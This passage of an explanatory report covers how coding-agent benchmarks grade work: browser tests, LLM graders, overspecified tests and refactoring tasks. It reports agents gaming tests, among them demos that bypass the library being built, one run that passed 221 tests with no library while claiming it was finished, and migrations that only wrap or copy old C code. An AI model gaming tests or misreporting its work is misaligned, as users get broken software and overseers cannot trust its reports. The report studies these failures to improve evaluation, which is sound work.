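Peng and colleagues had a language model rate the design of each project separately. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got almost the same design rating, 36.5 and 37.5 out of 100, although GPT-5.5 passed 37.2% of the cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 21.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 passed one percentage point more than GPT-5.5 but was rated 44.4. Despite the similar pass rates, its projects contained nearly ten times as much code as the originals, compared with about one and a half times for GPT-5.5.

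## Web applications tested through the browser

People use a web application by opening pages, typing into boxes and clicking buttons, so a black-box test has to do the same. Programmers call this end-to-end testing because a single click can involve the page, the server and the database, and the test fails if any of them doesn't work. A test for a shopping list might open the list in a real browser, type "Milk", click a button and check that "Milk" appears.

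Traditionally, a script clicks through the application in a browser, using a library such as Playwright. The script never calls the application's own functions, so it doesn't matter what an agent named them.

### SWE-Lancer: browser tests written by hand

The best-known early benchmark of this kind is SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI announced in February 2025 in *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It consists of more than 1,400 jobs from the freelancing site Upwork, for which customers paid $1 million in total. The jobs range from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature. In some tasks the agent writes the code. In the others it only chooses between proposals from freelancers, and its choice counts as correct if it matches the original manager's.

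Browser tests suit these coding jobs better than unit tests because customers describe what is wrong on the screen, and a browser test can check that.

According to OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, professional software engineers wrote the browser tests by hand, and each set went through three independent reviews. SWE-bench instead reuses the project's own tests. Grading otherwise works much as it does in SWE-bench. A script runs hidden tests on the agent's patch, here using Playwright.

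This care didn't remove every problem. Inspect Evals' *SWE-Lancer*, a public implementation of the benchmark, lists 198 coding tasks, all from the expense-tracking company Expensify, and leaves out three because of faults found later. A running application can also depend on things outside the project. In July 2025, OpenAI removed the tasks' need for an internet connection, which had been a major cause of variation in scores.

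GPT-4o originally solved 8.0% of the coding tasks in the public set, and eWeek's *OpenAI SWE-Lancer Research* gives 26.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at launch. A year later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) reported 81.4%. The task set changed in between, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but the benchmark now has much less room to separate strong models.

### What a script has to know about the page

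A browser script doesn't need the names of functions, but it does have to find the right button. Suppose an agent has to build an application from the request "I want to keep a shopping list and add items to it." A Playwright test could look like this:

```python
page.goto("http://localhost:3000/items")
page.locator("#item-name").fill("Milk")
page.get_by_role("button", name="Add item").click()
expect(page.get_by_text("Milk")).to_be_visible()
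```

The second line looks for a text box with the identifier `item-name`, which is written in the page's code and which users never see. Each of the following applications does what the user asked, and each fails:

| What the script relies on | A correct application that fails |
|---|---|
| The page address `/items` | Shows the list on the home page |
| The identifier `item-name` | Calls the text box `new-item` |
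| The label "Add item" | Labels the button "Save" |
| Typing first, then clicking | Shows the text box only after a click on "Add item" |
| Only one matching piece of text | Also shows the message "Milk added" |

The last application fails because Playwright finds two pieces of text containing "Milk" and stops with an error instead of choosing one.

This problem is smaller in SWE-Lancer because Expensify's application already exists, so the engineers could write their tests around its pages and buttons. When an agent builds the whole application, all of these details are new. The specification could list them, as SWE-Bench Pro lists functions, but someone who wants a shopping list application wouldn't normally specify the identifier of a text box.

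Some benchmarks use scripts anyway. *Asuka-Bench* (2026) mentions FrontendBench, which grades websites on 148 tasks with scripts for Puppeteer, a tool similar to Playwright. It contrasts FrontendBench with WebGen-Bench, which is more flexible because an agent does the clicking.

### Telling an agent to add an item

A browser agent is a language model that looks at a page, decides what to click or type, and looks again. Its test can be an instruction such as "Add Milk to the list and check that it appears." If the button is labelled "Save", the agent can work out that it should press it. *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance* (2026) contrasts the identifier `#submit-btn` with an instruction to click the main button in the checkout form. The paper's agent recovered from 67% of the errors that would have stopped a script.

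*WebGen-Bench* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collected 101 requests for websites and deliberately left out technical details, since people who can't program wouldn't supply them. One request is for a site where people can list their skills and search for others, with a background in the colour "cornsilk". GPT-4o drafted the tests, and two doctoral students revised them so that they covered every requirement and nothing else. Each of the 647 tests has an action and an expected result, such as searching for a skill and seeing only users who have it.

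A browser agent called WebVoyager, running a Qwen vision model, performs the action and answers YES, PARTIAL or NO. If it reaches its limit on steps without an answer, a further prompt forces it to decide. A PARTIAL counts as half a pass:

*accuracy = (number of YES + 0.5 × number of PARTIAL) / number of tests*

Lu and colleagues estimated that a person would need about 10.8 hours to run all 647 tests once, at a cost of $378. They had people run the tests on the websites built by three models, with three testers judging every case and a fourth settling disagreements. The browser agent gave the same answer as the testers in 86.1% to 94.4% of cases.

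These agreement figures overstate how well the agent grades, because most of the websites were poor. For the model with 94.4% agreement, the testers answered NO in 70.3% of cases, so a grader that always answered NO would have agreed with them at least that often. The total scores were still close, at 26.4%, 27.8% and 20.8% from the agent and 26.0%, 30.1% and 21.3% from the testers.

In 2025, the best general-purpose model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 27.8%, and a smaller model that Lu and colleagues trained to build websites scored 38.2%. Current models are far stronger, so these scores are mainly useful as an early baseline.

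### Vibe Code Bench

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026), from the model evaluation company Vals AI, requires agents to build more complete applications. Its 100 specifications, half of them reserved for the official scores, include a habit tracker, a service for finding parking spaces and a company tool for approving purchases. More than a quarter of the applications have to send email or take test payments. The agent gets up to five hours for each application.

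The benchmark has 964 workflows, which are tests averaging about ten steps each. A workflow for a social network might have the browser agent create an account, publish a post, comment on it and sign out. Product managers checked that each tested feature was either stated in the specification or, to a qualified engineer, clearly implied by it. This is nearly the standard that Aggarwal and Hu use to decide whether a unit test is overspecified. Details such as email addresses had to be in the specification too, unless the browser agent could choose its own.

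In the version that Tran and colleagues describe, grading works as follows:

1. A script starts the application. If it doesn't start, every workflow fails.
2. For each workflow, a browser agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 opens a new browser session and works through the steps, with at most 100 actions.
3. The agent marks each step as a pass or a fail.
4. The workflow passes if at least 90% of its steps pass. If the agent runs out of time and returns no result, the workflow fails.
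5. The application's score is the share of its workflows that pass.

Tran and colleagues chose a browser agent because it doesn't depend on fixed identifiers or require access to the code. But they still had to tell the models which technologies to use, including React for the pages and Supabase for the database, because the agent can only test a running application and the applications were otherwise too varied to evaluate consistently at scale.

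The best score in the March 2026 paper was 61.8%, by GPT-5.3-Codex. On Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), updated on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 83.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 80.9% and Gemini 4 Neon with 80.2%. The newer scores come from a stricter grader, so the improvement is probably larger than the difference in scores.

### When the grader makes the mistake

A script run twice on the same application normally gives the same result, unless a page loads slowly, but a browser agent may take a different route each time, so its grades can vary. To measure this variation, Tran and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade six applications from each of three models, five times each. The standard error of a model's score, a measure of chance variation, was between 1 and 3 percentage points. It was 3.5 to 5 points when the models rebuilt the applications from scratch,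 so the grader added less noise than the models did.

A consistent grader can still be wrong. Three people worked through 1,401 steps by hand in 18 of the applications, and any two of them agreed on 88.6% to 93.6% of the steps they shared. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with them on 86.4% on average, almost as often as they agreed among themselves. GPT-5.2 agreed with them on only 36.1%, which is worse than tossing a coin. It cost 9 cents per workflow, compared with $1.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which agreed with people about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. GPT-5.2 was also one of the better models at building the applications, so a model can program well and still be a poor tester.

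*WebTestBench* (2026) evaluates agents as testers of web applications. It found that the agents miss many defects, which leads to wrong acceptances, and easily mistake page updates for failures, which leads to wrong rejections.

Small grading errors add up over a workflow. Suppose the grader wrongly fails one working step in 50. If all ten steps of a workflow must pass, a perfect application fails about 18% of the time. If one failed step is allowed, it fails less than 2% of the time. The 90% rule therefore made the grader's mistakes less likely to fail a working application, but it also passed some workflows in which a step really was broken.

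Version 1.1.1, which Vals AI released in November 2026, addresses these two problems separately. Every step must now pass, but a second model checks each failure against the screenshots, the state of the page and the agent's recorded actions, and the failure counts only if this evidence supports it. Vals AI also removed or corrected steps that were impossible or ambiguous. It then regraded the applications the models had already built, and all scores fell because of the stricter rule. The second model reviews only failures, so it can correct wrong rejections but not wrong acceptances.

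It also has to rely on what the first agent recorded, which may not be enough. In *EvoWeb* (2026), engineers judged 300 cases that a browser agent had also judged, without seeing its verdicts. They could decide 261 cases from the screenshots, and agreed with the agent on 95.0% of them. For the other 39, they had to inspect the application itself, and agreed on only 38.5%. Those cases were presumably harder, but a reviewer who sees only screenshots may still miss the agent's worst mistakes.

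An agent could find a route through the application once and save it as a repeatable script, but producing that script is difficult. *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (2026) explains that agents try to reach a goal by any route that works, and that some record their actions in phrases such as "Click the Search button", which Playwright can't run. Converting these phrases into exact identifiers is error-prone. In a benchmark, the saved script also fits only the application it came from, because another agent's version of the same application, such as a shopping list, will have different buttons.

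A more promising compromise is for the agent to look at the page and then write short scripts as it tests. *ViBench* uses a grader of this type and reports 99% agreement with experts over 1,082 steps. *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (2026) compared three ways for Claude Opus 4.7 to test applications. Accuracy was 83.3% when it ran Playwright scripts, 82.4% when it used the mouse and keyboard, and 76.5% when it read the code without opening a browser. The first two methods were nearly equal in accuracy, but the scripts cost less and did better on the study's main scores, because an agent with a mouse has trouble locating things on the screen.

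### A component library needs a demo page

Some products are component libraries rather than applications. A component library is a collection of parts, such as tables and menus, that programmers build into their own pages. A browser can display a table only as part of a page, so a browser test of the library needs a demo page and actually tests that page.

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) examined what agents deliver in this situation. The three Microsoft researchers gave agents a working data table from Fluent UI, a library for the web framework React, and asked them to rebuild it as a reusable library for Angular, a different framework. The instructions were to build "standalone, reusable building blocks", not a single large demo.

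Each of the 222 Playwright tests compares one behaviour with the original, which passes all of them. The tests open each example at an address containing a fixed identifier, so they can run on any demo that uses those identifiers, however its code is organised.

Two agents, running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, attempted the task three times under each of three conditions. In the first, they had no access to the tests. In the second, they could run the tests and see which passed, but they couldn't see the tests' code, and the instructions described the tests as an aid and not the goal. The third condition dropped that warning and some other guidance from the instructions.

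Ma and colleagues then read the code for selecting, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation, to see if the demo used the library for these features or had its own copy:

| Agent | Access to the tests | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs in which the demo bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | With the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
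| Claude Opus 4.7 | Without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | With the warning | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Without the warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

In seven of the 12 runs with access to the tests, at least one of the four features worked only because the demo had its own code for it. A programmer who installed the library would have found that feature missing or untested. One GPT-5.5 run passed 221 tests with a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, although its closing message described the library's parts as finished. The run in which GPT-5.5 never ran the tests scored 161.

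To confirm their reading of the code, Ma and colleagues disabled the library's resizing code in two submissions that had both earned a perfect score of 222 on the browser tests. The GPT-5.5 submission still passed all 29 resizing tests because its demo didn't use that code. The Claude submission failed 12 of them.

The zeros for the runs without access need careful interpretation because those agents delivered no demo, so nothing could have bypassed the library. Their libraries were real and included the four features, but 33 to 74 behaviours were missing or wrong. The agents had checked their work with their own unit tests, which didn't cover much of the clicking and dragging. One considered testing in a browser and decided against it. Skipping browser testing probably hurt their results, since Tran and colleagues found that models that used the browser more while building an application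 tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.72 across 16 models).

The experiment covered 18 runs of one task. It shows that agents can pass nearly every test without delivering the library, but not how often they would do so elsewhere. Most benchmarks also hide their tests completely, so agents can't build a demo around them.

Graders could prevent the bypass by writing the demo themselves and having it load the agent's library, so that code outside the library would get no credit. But the demo would have to call the library's components by name, so the agent would need a list of those names in advance, as in SWE-Bench Pro. Without a list, somebody has to fit the demo to each submission. Ma and colleagues did this by hand for the six libraries that agents built without access to the tests.

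## Loosening the tests and grading the same patches again

Fitting a demo page or a test to every submission is slow. If an existing test is too strict, loosening it once for all submissions may be quicker. Teams on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard publish their agents' patches, so a researcher can run a loosened test on patches that failed before without rerunning the agents. Aggarwal and Hu did this in November 2026, after two language models had picked out the overspecified tests.

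### Why overspecified tests are hard to prove

It is easy to prove that tests are too weak. If a patch for the CSV export task passes every test but crashes on an empty report, anyone can reproduce the crash by running the patch on an empty report.

A failed patch is much weaker evidence that the test is at fault, because the patch may be wrong. To rule that out, someone has to show that the patch gives an acceptable result for every input the task covers, and no number of successful runs can cover them all.

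People can find overspecified tests by reading the tasks one at a time, as in OpenAI's audits. But repeating this for every benchmark takes a lot of work, and it produces few labeled tasks to check an automatic method against.

### Two judges and a four-point scale

The two judges were Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. For each task, they received the specification and the tests, but not the project's code or the gold patch. They had to decide whether every correct fix that competent developers might write from the specification alone would pass the fail-to-pass tests.

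Before giving a score, a judge lists everything the tests require of a patch. It marks each requirement as stated in the specification, settled by convention or left open, and for each open one it tries to describe a reasonable fix that would break it. The scale runs from 1 to 4, and the examples here come from the judges' instructions:

| Score | Meaning | Issue | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Directly specified | `q.clear()` leaves items in a queue | Clears the queue and checks that it is empty |
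| 2 | Reasonably specified | `round_half(2.5)` returns 2.0 instead of 3.0 | Also checks that `round_half(-2.5)` returns -3.0 |
| 3 | Mildly overspecified | An unknown export format should give a clear error | Requires one exact error message |
| 4 | Significantly overspecified | Saving a user whose name contains an emoji crashes | Calls the private function `_normalize_name()` and requires `"?"` in place of the emoji |

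One reasonable fix that fails the test is enough for a 3 or 4, even if most developers would happen to do what the test requires. The panel flags a task only if both judges give it at least a 3.

Aggarwal and Hu developed the instructions on 138 tasks with a known answer and then ran the judges once on 206 others:

| Known answer | Source of the tasks | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Overspecified | SWE-bench tasks left out of SWE-bench Verified, where all three reviewers thought the tests might reject valid fixes | 65 of 67 (97%) |
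| Overspecified | SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Zheng, Shang and colleagues later repaired because of narrow tests | 35 of 45 (78%) |
| Sound | SWE-bench Verified tasks that all three reviewers approved and at least 90% of the top 30 submissions solved, with differing patches | 4 of 94 (4%) |

The panel caught 100 of the 112 overspecified tasks, or 89%. GPT-6.1 Sol alone caught 94% but also flagged 18% of the sound tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 alone had the same totals as the panel on these tasks.

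The four false flags may not all be mistakes. In each case, both judges pointed to a choice that the test requires but the specification leaves open, such as the order of a list or the wording of an error message. By the judges' definition, such a test is arguably overspecified, though harmless in practice because nearly all the agents made the required choice anyway.

The bigger weakness of this validation is that it uses only clear cases. The reviewers agreed about these cases, and nearly all the agents also agreed about the sound tasks. Nobody has measured the judges' accuracy on borderline tasks, which are common in a real benchmark.

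The judges' verdicts were fairly stable. Repeating the same instructions on the 138 development tasks changed six flags, and showing the judges the gold patch changed five. Judging all 1,343 tasks in the study cost $94.

### How many tasks the judges flagged

The panel flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro (35%). If the error rates from the validation held for all of SWE-bench Verified, false flags and missed tasks would almost cancel out, and the true share would also be about 23%.

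The 35% figure for SWE-Bench Pro is less certain, because there were no tasks known to be sound on which to measure how often sound tasks were wrongly flagged. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers reviewed the same 731 tasks to repair them, and repaired or discarded 141 (19%) mainly because the tests depended on something the specification didn't state. Each task was counted under only one defect, so the problem may affect more than 141 tasks, but the difference suggests that 35% could be too high.

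Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, reported a very different number for SWE-bench Verified. They examined all 500 tasks by hand and found 68 in which the pull request and the issue don't match. Only one of these had an "unspecified literal", meaning an exact value that the test requires and the issue never gives. That task, `astropy__astropy-13033`, asks for an error message that tells the user which required columns are missing. The test accepts only one wording, which lists the expected columns next to the ones found, so a message that names the missing column differently fails.

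Different definitions explain part of the gap between one task and 117. Wang and colleagues' automatic checker reports an unspecified literal only if the test contains a fixed value, the gold patch adds that value to the code, and the issue doesn't contain it. A function name that the issue leaves out, such as `get_annotation`, doesn't count. If a pull request does more than the issue asks, they put the task in a separate category. They also count problems that don't cause wrong rejections, such as a pull request that only finishes an earlier fix.

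Even so, a count of one seems too low. The Django date field task, whose test requires `"0-0-0"`, appears to meet all three conditions. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) also cites that test as one that enforces an unstated return value. The reviewers in 2024 probably removed most of the obvious cases. Wang and colleagues found unspecified literals in 15.9% of the 2,438 tasks in SWE-Gym, a similar collection that nobody had screened by hand.

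Agents did much worse on the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's panel flagged. On average, 31% of the top 30 submissions solved a flagged task, compared with 88% for an unflagged task. Flagged tasks also tend to be harder, since the panel flagged 58% of the tasks that reviewers expected to take more than an hour and 13% of those under 15 minutes. But at every level of difficulty, the gap in solve rates was more than 50 percentage points.

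We would expect this if the flagged tests reject correct patches. But the judges could also have been picking up on something else that makes a task hard, and the failed patches might be wrong. To check, Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests and graded the same patches again.

### The regrading experiment

They took the failed patches of the top 30 submissions and kept those that failed at least one fail-to-pass test but no pass-to-pass test. A patch that breaks existing behaviour has other problems, which a looser test wouldn't fix. This left 2,186 patches on 108 of the 117 flagged tasks. The procedure then had three steps:

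1. Claude Opus 5.5 receives the specification, the tests, the gold patch and the judges' explanations. It edits the tests as little as possible so that they accept other reasonable fixes, or declines if it thinks the tests are fair. It never sees an agent's patch.
2. A script checks the loosened tests in three ways. At least one fail-to-pass test must still fail on the old code, the gold patch must pass every test, and patches that passed the original tests must still pass.
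3. The script grades the failed patches again with the loosened tests.

In one Django task, `django__django-11790`, the username box on the login form had lost its `maxlength` attribute, which limits how much text a user can enter. The original test checks that Django stores the limit as the integer 255. One agent's patch stored it as the string `'255'`, as Django does elsewhere, which produces the same web page. The loosened test checks for `maxlength="255"` in the page, and 22 of the 23 patches that had failed pass it.

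A looser test will accept more patches even if the original was fair, so a high pass rate means little without a comparison. For comparison, Aggarwal and Hu used 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged and that had suitable failed patches. In one version of the experiment, they told the model that these tests were fine but that it had to loosen one requirement anyway, and in the other they let it decline.

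| Tasks | Instructions to the model | Tasks with valid loosened tests | Failed patches that now pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 flagged | Loosen or decline, with the judges' explanations | 93 | 1,331 of 2,186 (61%) |
| 108 flagged | Loosen or decline, without the explanations | 82 | 49% of 2,186 |
| 79 unflagged | Loosen one requirement | 76 | 120 of 417 (29%) |
| 79 unflagged | Loosen or decline, without the explanations | 0 | 0 of 417 |

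The 61% pass rate counts the patches for 15 tasks as failures because the model declined to loosen those tasks' tests. Among the patches that the script graded again, 72% passed.

The 29% comes mostly from five tasks, which account for 96 of the 120 patches. On the other 74 tasks, only 8% of the patches that failed the original tests passed the loosened ones. Aggarwal and Hu read some of the patches for the five tasks and found that in four of them, loosening a fair test had let wrong patches through. The patches they read for those four fixed the case in the issue but missed a related one that the original test had covered.

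The 29% is imprecise because it comes from so few tasks. The 95% confidence interval for its difference from 61% runs from 14 to 50 percentage points, so loosening clearly affects flagged tests differently, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

The 0% reflects the fact that the model left the tests unchanged for all 79 unflagged tasks, so no verdict could change. Under the same instructions, it loosened the tests for 82 of the 108 flagged tasks, which shows that it can distinguish the two groups without the judges' explanations. But the model, Claude Opus 5.5, was also one of the two judges, so the agreement is partly with its own judgments. The experiment also left out the 87 tasks that only one judge had flagged, which were presumably the hardest to classify.

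### Why the gain is an upper bound

If every patch that passes the loosened tests counts as a success, each of the top 30 submissions gains 33 to 60 solved tasks, and 28 of the 30 change rank. A submission that used GPT-5.2 gains the most, rising from 359 solved tasks (71.8%) to 419 (83.8%) and from 23rd place to 14th. One of the two submissions tied for first place, which used Claude Opus 4.5, gains 41 tasks but drops to third.

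These gains are upper bounds, because a patch can be wrong in a way that the loosened test no longer checks. Aggarwal and Hu give the example of `pylint-4661`, a different task from the one about class diagrams. Pylint used to keep its data in `~/.pylint.d`. A user asked for it to follow XDG, a convention for where Linux programs store their files, and named `~/.local/share/` as the right place. The developers chose the cache directory instead, and Pylint's *Frequently Asked Questions* still gives `~/.cache/pylint` as the location on Linux. The original test requires the cache directory, and none of the top 30 submissions passed it.

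The loosened test accepts any absolute path that names pylint, as long as it isn't the old folder and isn't directly in the home directory:

| Where a patch stores the data | Does the issue support this? | Original test | Loosened test |
|---|---|---|---|
| `~/.cache/pylint` | Arguably, since XDG also has a place for caches | Passes | Passes |
| `~/.local/share/pylint` | Yes, it names this location | Fails | Passes |
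| `/tmp/pylint` | No | Fails | Passes |
| `~/.pylint.d` | No, this is the old location | Fails | Fails |

All 30 failed patches pass the loosened test. At least one of them uses the location named in the issue and should pass. But a patch that put the data in `/tmp`, which many computers empty when they restart, would pass too.

The three checks can't prevent this. They make sure a loosened test still rejects the old code and accepts patches that passed before, but a test that is far too loose can do both. To catch the `/tmp` problem, the checks would need wrong patches that the new test must reject, or a person would have to read the patches that now pass.

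The 33 to 60 tasks are an upper bound only for the tests that the model loosened. Some of the 87 tasks with a single flag and some of the 15 for which the model declined may also have overspecified tests. The total number of successes lost to overspecified tests could therefore be higher, even if some of the patches that now pass are wrong.

### Changing the specification instead

Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-Bench Pro by adding missing requirements to the specification and leaving the tests unchanged. They argue that weakening a test to fit the specification changes what the benchmark measures.

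One of Dan and colleagues' tasks, from the security scanner vuls, is to list the applications installed on a Mac. If the program can't read an application's name, the original instructions led agents to report `Sample.app`, but the test requires `Sample`. The repaired specification says to remove the `.app` extension. No system had solved this task before the repair, and all five that they show solved it afterwards.

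To check each repair, they gave the new specification to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, and they released the repair only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. This is better evidence than anything in the loosening experiment because it shows directly that someone can pass by following the specification.

Rewriting the specification also takes far more work than loosening the tests. Loosening the tests for 108 tasks cost about $7 in model calls, whereas 23 engineers spent 404 hours on SWE-Bench Pro, though they were reviewing several kinds of defect. A new specification also means running every agent again, because the agents wrote the old patches without seeing it.

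Expanding the specification doesn't suit tests that check incidental details of how the gold patch is written, because stating those details gives away the solution. Dan and colleagues discarded tasks with such tests. A longer specification also leaves fewer design decisions to the agent, which was already a drawback of SWE-Bench Pro.

### Rewriting a test for one patch

A test that has to work for every submission can't use a name that only one agent chose. In the battery task from the first section, the agent's function worked but was called `voltage_to_percent`, which isn't the name in the project's test. A model that loosens the test without seeing the patch has no access to the agent's name for the function, so the loosened test would have to reach the calculation another way or stop checking it.

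UserSWE, which Wu and colleagues released in October 2026, solves this by rewriting the test for the patch being graded. It simulates a user who talks to the agent over several turns, and a script runs the tests after each turn. If a test fails only because of the solution's structure, a judge model can propose a replacement, and a pass on the replacement is called an equivalent pass. In the battery task, the replacement looks for a function that takes one argument and then checks every value the original test checked.

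Each proposal must meet three requirements. A reviewer model decides whether it meets the third. The reviewer comes from a different company than the judge, because models tend to give higher ratings to output from their own model family.

| Requirement | The battery task | Refused proposals that failed here first |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's code passes the new test and breaks no existing behaviour | Met | 47 |
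| The old code fails the new test | Met | 6 |
| The reviewer agrees that the new test still checks the requested behaviour | Met | 9 |

Eleven agents attempted 72 tasks each. The judges made at least one proposal in 14.6% of these 792 attempts, and 51.2% of the proposals succeeded. Since 62 proposals were refused, about 65 succeeded, so at most about 8% of attempts were equivalent passes. This gives some idea of how often a different name or structure was the only thing wrong, though UserSWE is not a random sample of coding tasks.

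For each of the 47 refusals in the first row, a judge model had flagged the patch as possibly deserving an equivalent pass, but the code then failed the rewritten test or broke something else. Some of the rewritten tests may have been faulty, but an `AttributeError` in the log doesn't mean that the code behind the missing name works.

The second requirement is weak when the task calls for a new function. The old code has no function for reading the battery, so it fails any test that calls one, even a test that doesn't check the values. In such cases, catching a test that is too loose depends almost entirely on the reviewer.

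The reviewer's decisions can be debatable. In one task, the agent had to add an option that limits how long a command may run, and the original test compared a whole data structure with a stored copy. The replacement test set the limit from the command line and checked that it took effect. The reviewer approved this test, while noting that it no longer checked some other fields. In another task, an option had to accept a list of file paths, and the reviewer rejected the proposed test because it checked a single path.

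Tests written for one patch keep more of the original checks than tests loosened for all patches. But the judge writes them with the patch in view, which makes it easier to excuse the patch's mistakes. Two agents on the same task may also face different tests, so their scores are comparable only if the judges are equally lenient with both.

### Leaderboards with an audit trail

All of these repairs change scores after the fact, and readers of a leaderboard usually can't tell which tests somebody has questioned or changed. In an article accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, Ganhotra proposes a rule for this: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each published score should come with:

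- the results of any manual review of the benchmark, and what the reviewers removed
- the names and other details that the tests require without saying so
- the steps taken to keep answers from leaking, and how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one.

Ganhotra wants the same for companies' internal benchmarks. For example, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 gives a score of 73.1% on a benchmark called Expert-SWE, with no information about what the benchmark contains or how anyone checked it.

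The second score can already be calculated for SWE-bench Verified, because Aggarwal and Hu published their data. The top 30 submissions solve about 74% of all 500 tasks on average, and 88% of the tasks that the panel didn't flag. The unflagged tasks are also easier, so the higher figure isn't a corrected score, but the two scores together show how much depends on the disputed tests. When Wang and colleagues excluded their 68 mismatched tasks, scores rose by 2.8 points on average and 84 of 131 agents changed rank, most by only one or two places.

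Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, argues that grading saved results with a changed grader is a new measurement, so anyone who does it should record the grader's version and publish a list of the differences between the old and new grades. In one case Liu examined, a faulty check misread four files and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points without any error message. Aggarwal and Hu guarded against one such mistake by rerunning the original tests themselves. If a patch's published failure didn't recur on their computers, they didn't attribute its later pass to a looser test.

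## Refactoring: tests that pass when nothing has changed

Loosening or rewriting a test only helps if some test would pass on finished work and fail on unfinished work. Refactoring often has no such test. Unit tests check behaviour, which a refactoring is supposed to leave unchanged. They give the same results before and after the change, so an agent can pass them all without changing any code.

### Why an empty patch gets full marks

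This follows from the grading rule in the first section, where *b* is the old code, *h* the gold patch and *g* the agent's patch. The fail-to-pass set *F* holds the tests that fail on *b* and pass on *b + h*. If *h* is a pure refactoring, *b* and *b + h* behave identically, so any test of behaviour gives the same result on both:

*t(b) = t(b + h)*

A test that gives the same result before and after the refactoring cannot belong to the fail-to-pass set *F*. If it passes both times, it belongs to the pass-to-pass set *P*. If *g* is an empty patch, *b + g* is the same code as *b*. Every test in *P* passes on *b* by definition, and *F* is empty, so the empty patch resolves the task.

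Writing more tests of behaviour doesn't help. Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE Refactor Bench* that the old code already passes every test the restructured code has to pass.

SWE-bench avoids this problem because Jimenez and colleagues discarded every candidate task without a fail-to-pass test. Even so, about 4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are refactorings. In each, at least one test fails on the old code, so either the behaviour changed a little or the test uses a name that the gold patch introduced.

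For example, a user writes, "The price calculation is duplicated in `invoices.py` and `quotes.py`. Please put it in one place."

```python
# invoices.py
def invoice_total(prices):
    subtotal = sum(prices)
    return round(subtotal * 1.2, 2)

# quotes.py
def quote_total(prices):
    subtotal = sum(prices)
    return round(subtotal * 1.2, 2)
```

The project has two tests. One imports `invoice_total` and checks that `invoice_total([10, 5])` returns 18, and the other does the same for `quote_total`. Three agents submit patches:

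| Patch | Is the duplication gone? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | No | Both tests pass |
| Correct, with a rename: puts the calculation in `total_with_tax` in a new file, `pricing.py`, deletes the two old functions, and updates every call and both tests | Yes | Both tests fail |
| Cosmetic: renames the variable `subtotal` to `net` and adds a comment | No | Both tests pass |

The grading script restores the project's own tests, which import the deleted functions, so the only patch that did the refactoring fails. If this were a published library, failing that patch would be reasonable, because other people's programs might import `invoice_total` too. An agent could also have kept both old names as one-line functions that call the shared one, and that patch would pass with the same score as the empty patch.

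If the developer's patch came with a test for `pricing.total_with_tax`, the empty and cosmetic patches would fail, but so would a good patch that named the function `add_tax`. An agent that added `total_with_tax` but left the old code alone would pass, even though the project would then have three copies of the calculation instead of two.

Renames also interfere with tests outside benchmarks. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) had GPT-5.1 refactor 230 short Java snippets for readability, five times in a row. They had usable unit tests for 154 of the snippets but often couldn't run them directly, because the model had renamed or rearranged methods or because the researchers had done so themselves to see how the model coped with meaningless names.

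Peitek and colleagues wrote a script that tried to change the names back to those in the tests, then reviewed the remaining failures by hand. Some were superficial, such as when the model had reworded an error message or returned a general `List` where the test required an `ArrayList`. After these corrections, 98.2% of 59,489 test results were passes. The real failures were mostly in edge cases such as empty input. They don't report how many tests would have failed without the corrections, so the size of the problem is unknown.

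### Passing the tests without doing the work

Hong and colleagues' benchmark measures how often agents pass without making the requested change. Its 20 tasks are migrations, in which the agent has to move a whole project to another programming language, framework, platform or build tool. Migrations are larger than ordinary refactorings, but they too are meant to preserve the program's behaviour. Hong and colleagues made the tests by running the original programs and recording 130,118 results that the new versions have to reproduce.

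Of 520 attempts, 118 passed every test. A language model then compared the old and new code to check whether the migration had happened, and rejected 30 of the 118. Agents that passed without migrating the code had typically copied the old C code into the new file unchanged, or written a thin layer of Rust that calls the old C code to do all the work.

"Without migrating" is too harsh for some of the 30. Five of them did rewrite cmark, a Markdown converter, from C to Rust, and met seven of the eight criteria. They failed the last, which requires good Rust design as well as a change of language, because their Rust followed the C statement by statement, including its manual memory management. This gives up much of the safety that people move to Rust for.

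Two researchers judged 156 of the attempts without seeing the model's verdicts and agreed with them on 140. In 14 of the 16 disagreements, the model had rejected a migration that the researcher accepted. The check is therefore somewhat too strict, although most of those 14 attempts would have failed the tests anyway.

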